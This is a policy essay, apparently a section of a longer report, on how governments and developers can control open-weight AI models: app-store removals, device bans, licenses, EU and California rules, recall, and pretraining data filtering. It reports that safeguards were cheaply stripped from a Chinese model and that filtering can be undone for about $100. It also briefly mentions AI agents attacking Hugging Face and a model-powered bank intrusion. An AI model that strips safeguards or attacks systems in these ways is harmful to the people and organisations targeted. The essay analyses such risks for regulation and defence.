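On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used personal data. The next day the company's chatbot app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Deepseek Disappears From App Stores in Italy as Data Protection Authority Investigates* reports that DeepSeek appears to have withdrawn the app voluntarily.

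The Italian Data Protection Authority issued its order on 30 January, after the app had become unavailable. It said in its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the two companies behind the chatbot had claimed not to operate in Italy. The order forbids them to collect, process or store Italian users' data until they fix the problems the authority found, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

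The order restricted what two companies could do with personal data, although news reports called it a block on DeepSeek's model. Italians and Italian businesses that download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own computers send the companies no data, so the order gives the authority no reason to intervene.

Even for the chatbot, removal from an app store has limited effect. It prevents new installations, but it normally leaves the app on phones that already have it and does not close the company's website. A government can also order internet providers to block the site, but users can get around the block with a VPN.

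Such an order works best on a company that wants to keep doing business in the country. When the same Italian authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy practices and returned about four weeks later.

### Bans on use

A government can also tell people not to use a model, starting with its own staff. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices in late January 2025, and a few days later Australia ordered its government agencies to remove the company's products from their systems. These bans are easy to enforce because the agencies manage the devices. They kept officials from sending government data to DeepSeek, but everyone else in Texas and Australia could still use the app.

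The House committees propose to go further and bar Chinese models from federal systems, work under federal contracts, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The rule on contractors would force many private companies to choose between the models and government business.

Companies would first need to know which models they have. The software company Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the public found out only after an independent developer identified the original. The committees therefore also recommend a provenance standard (a common way of recording where a model came from) and a list of the AI components in each product. A supplier that concealed a model's origin could still be hard to catch.

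Replacing a model can also take time. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. An overnight ban could therefore disrupt the business more than it reduced the risk.

A ban on dealing with the developer would achieve less, because companies can use its models without any transaction for the government to forbid. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, and Airbnb runs its modified Chinese models on American infrastructure.

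The Commerce Department has considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, according to an Axios story summarized in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The list mainly restricts exports *to* listed companies, although the summary says that listing the laboratories would in effect block American access to their technology. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already listed, and anyone can still download its newest weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any companies in response to the distillation allegations.

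### Licenses and people who modify models

A developer can publish weights under a license that forbids certain uses and sue a company that breaks the terms, but only if it discovers the violation. The license is unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal. The developer may also be unable to revoke the license later. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license, which is irrevocable for users who follow its terms.

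Under EU law, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model has systemic risk. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), they can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate unfairly. They lose it if they require large users to buy a separate license, as some Chinese developers now do.

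Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold described earlier, as an indication of such a change. Someone who makes such a change to a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

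The compute rule does not cover the modification that matters most for safety, the removal of a model's refusals. According to the House report, testers reduced the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's newest model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. At $4 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier, that would pay for about 1.6 x 10^21 FLOP. Even the fallback threshold for a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown is about 2,000 times as high.

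Since the compute rule is only an indication, the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards changed the model's systemic risk significantly. It would be clearer to add a rule for anyone who publishes or sells a version with the safeguards deliberately removed, however much compute they used. This would reach companies and known individuals and give websites a reason to delete these versions, but it would not stop someone who modified a model in private.

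### Why SB 1047 covered only copies the developer controlled

SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to require an off switch by law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and completely, according to Inside Global Tech. Lumenova AI (2024) summarized an early definition of shutdown as covering a model and all its derivatives in the possession of the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

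A later version of the bill was narrower. In July 2024 the law firm Orrick (2024) wrote that the state could seek the modification, shutdown or deletion of models and derivatives "controlled by developers". The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had limited the shutdown duty because open-source developers feared they would have to switch off copies on other people's computers. Since nobody can do that, the duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model.

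The change made the duty possible to fulfill but excluded downloaded copies from it. To address those copies, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through modified versions.

SB 1047 was also stricter than SB 53, California's current law, about reporting unintended leaks of model weights. Its list of reportable incidents included the theft, inadvertent release and escape of a model's weights, whereas SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if someone is hurt.

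### What "recall" can mean in the EU

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to recall a model, but the Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. This definition suits a product held by known customers, but a published model has no customer list, and sending back a file does not delete the sender's copy.

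For published weights, a recall could realistically mean that the developer:

- deletes the official files and asks websites to remove other copies;
- asks cloud companies and large known users to stop running the model;
- publishes a warning that explains the danger, and a safer version if it has one.

A developer that did all this would probably have complied, because the definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve. The Commission could then reduce the number of law-abiding users, but the danger from users who ignore the law would remain.

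The Commission would also need to address the order to the right company. When a developer uploads a model to another company's website, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. Article 93 applies to providers, so it does not appear to let the Commission order the company that runs the website to delete the model.

Foreign developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if they give the weights away, so the Commission has someone to contact. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market can become the provider instead. The Commission could then act against that company, which is within its reach.

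### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Since a developer cannot control published weights, researchers have tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

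The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed all of them, 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. This filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions related to dangerous work. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder of two formats, but matched the ordinary model in other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

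But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. An additional safeguard helped prevent this, although none of the defenses withstood a combined attack. The models were also small. By the formula given earlier, each took about 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/4,000 of California's threshold for a frontier model.

Later studies suggest that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of only about 30.

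A study by the UK AI Security Institute and others is less encouraging about how long the protection lasts. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that analyze proteins, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that excluded proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. Yet even for the largest model, restoring the lost abilities cost at most about $80 in computing time.

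Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could undo the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 if they already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the main obstacle. Their harmless substitute and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise. So filtering may stop an amateur with a rented computer, but probably not a well-funded group with its own biologists.

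Filtering may also be a poor way to limit hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work, because the two are closely related. They also cite a team that tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers of open models should still filter for biological threats, since doing so requires few resources, but should not treat it as proof that a model is safe to publish.

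### Must the decision come before release?

Many people conclude from all this that someone must decide whether a model is safe to publish before its developer publishes it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of openness, with the choice depending on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests to cover sufficiently capable open models as well as closed ones, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. He also calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. (Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from limits on open competitors.)

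Events in 2026 strengthen the case. In September, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos could. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack might have succeeded without the model, but no developer could have closed the attacker's account.

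One reply is that society can adapt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their developers time to warn the public and prepare. The House committees respond that we can no longer assume China's models are six months behind in areas such as hacking. But five months is close to six and fits the AI Security Institute's July estimate, so defenders had a fair idea of when to expect such a model.

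How organizations used the time to prepare is a harder question, because Project Glasswing helped only a limited number of them. A government that relies on adaptation should therefore fund it, for example by giving hospitals and small utilities early access to defensive tools.

Defenders also benefit from open models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team had to use a Chinese open-weight model, according to Rosenquist's *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*. This is good evidence that defenders need at least one capable model that no other company can switch off or restrict, but not that they need every new model to be open on the day it is finished. They could use a model through a trusted-partner program before it is published.

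The most difficult objection to an American rule on publication is that it would bind American developers but leave Chinese models available. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading website for open models over the past year, and the highest-ranked American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The Atlantic Council argues that a ban on using Chinese models would hurt American start-ups and researchers, and Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that it would invite retaliation.

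This objection is strong when a Chinese open model is just as capable. For the reasons given in the debate over publishing weights, it is much weaker when the American model would be the first open model with a dangerous ability. A review before release should therefore compare a model with the best open models from any country.

The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, foreigners could keep the Chinese weights they already had, but these would gradually fall behind newer models, and an American decision to publish weights would matter more. The United States and China might then both have reasons to hold back their most dangerous models, even without an agreement.
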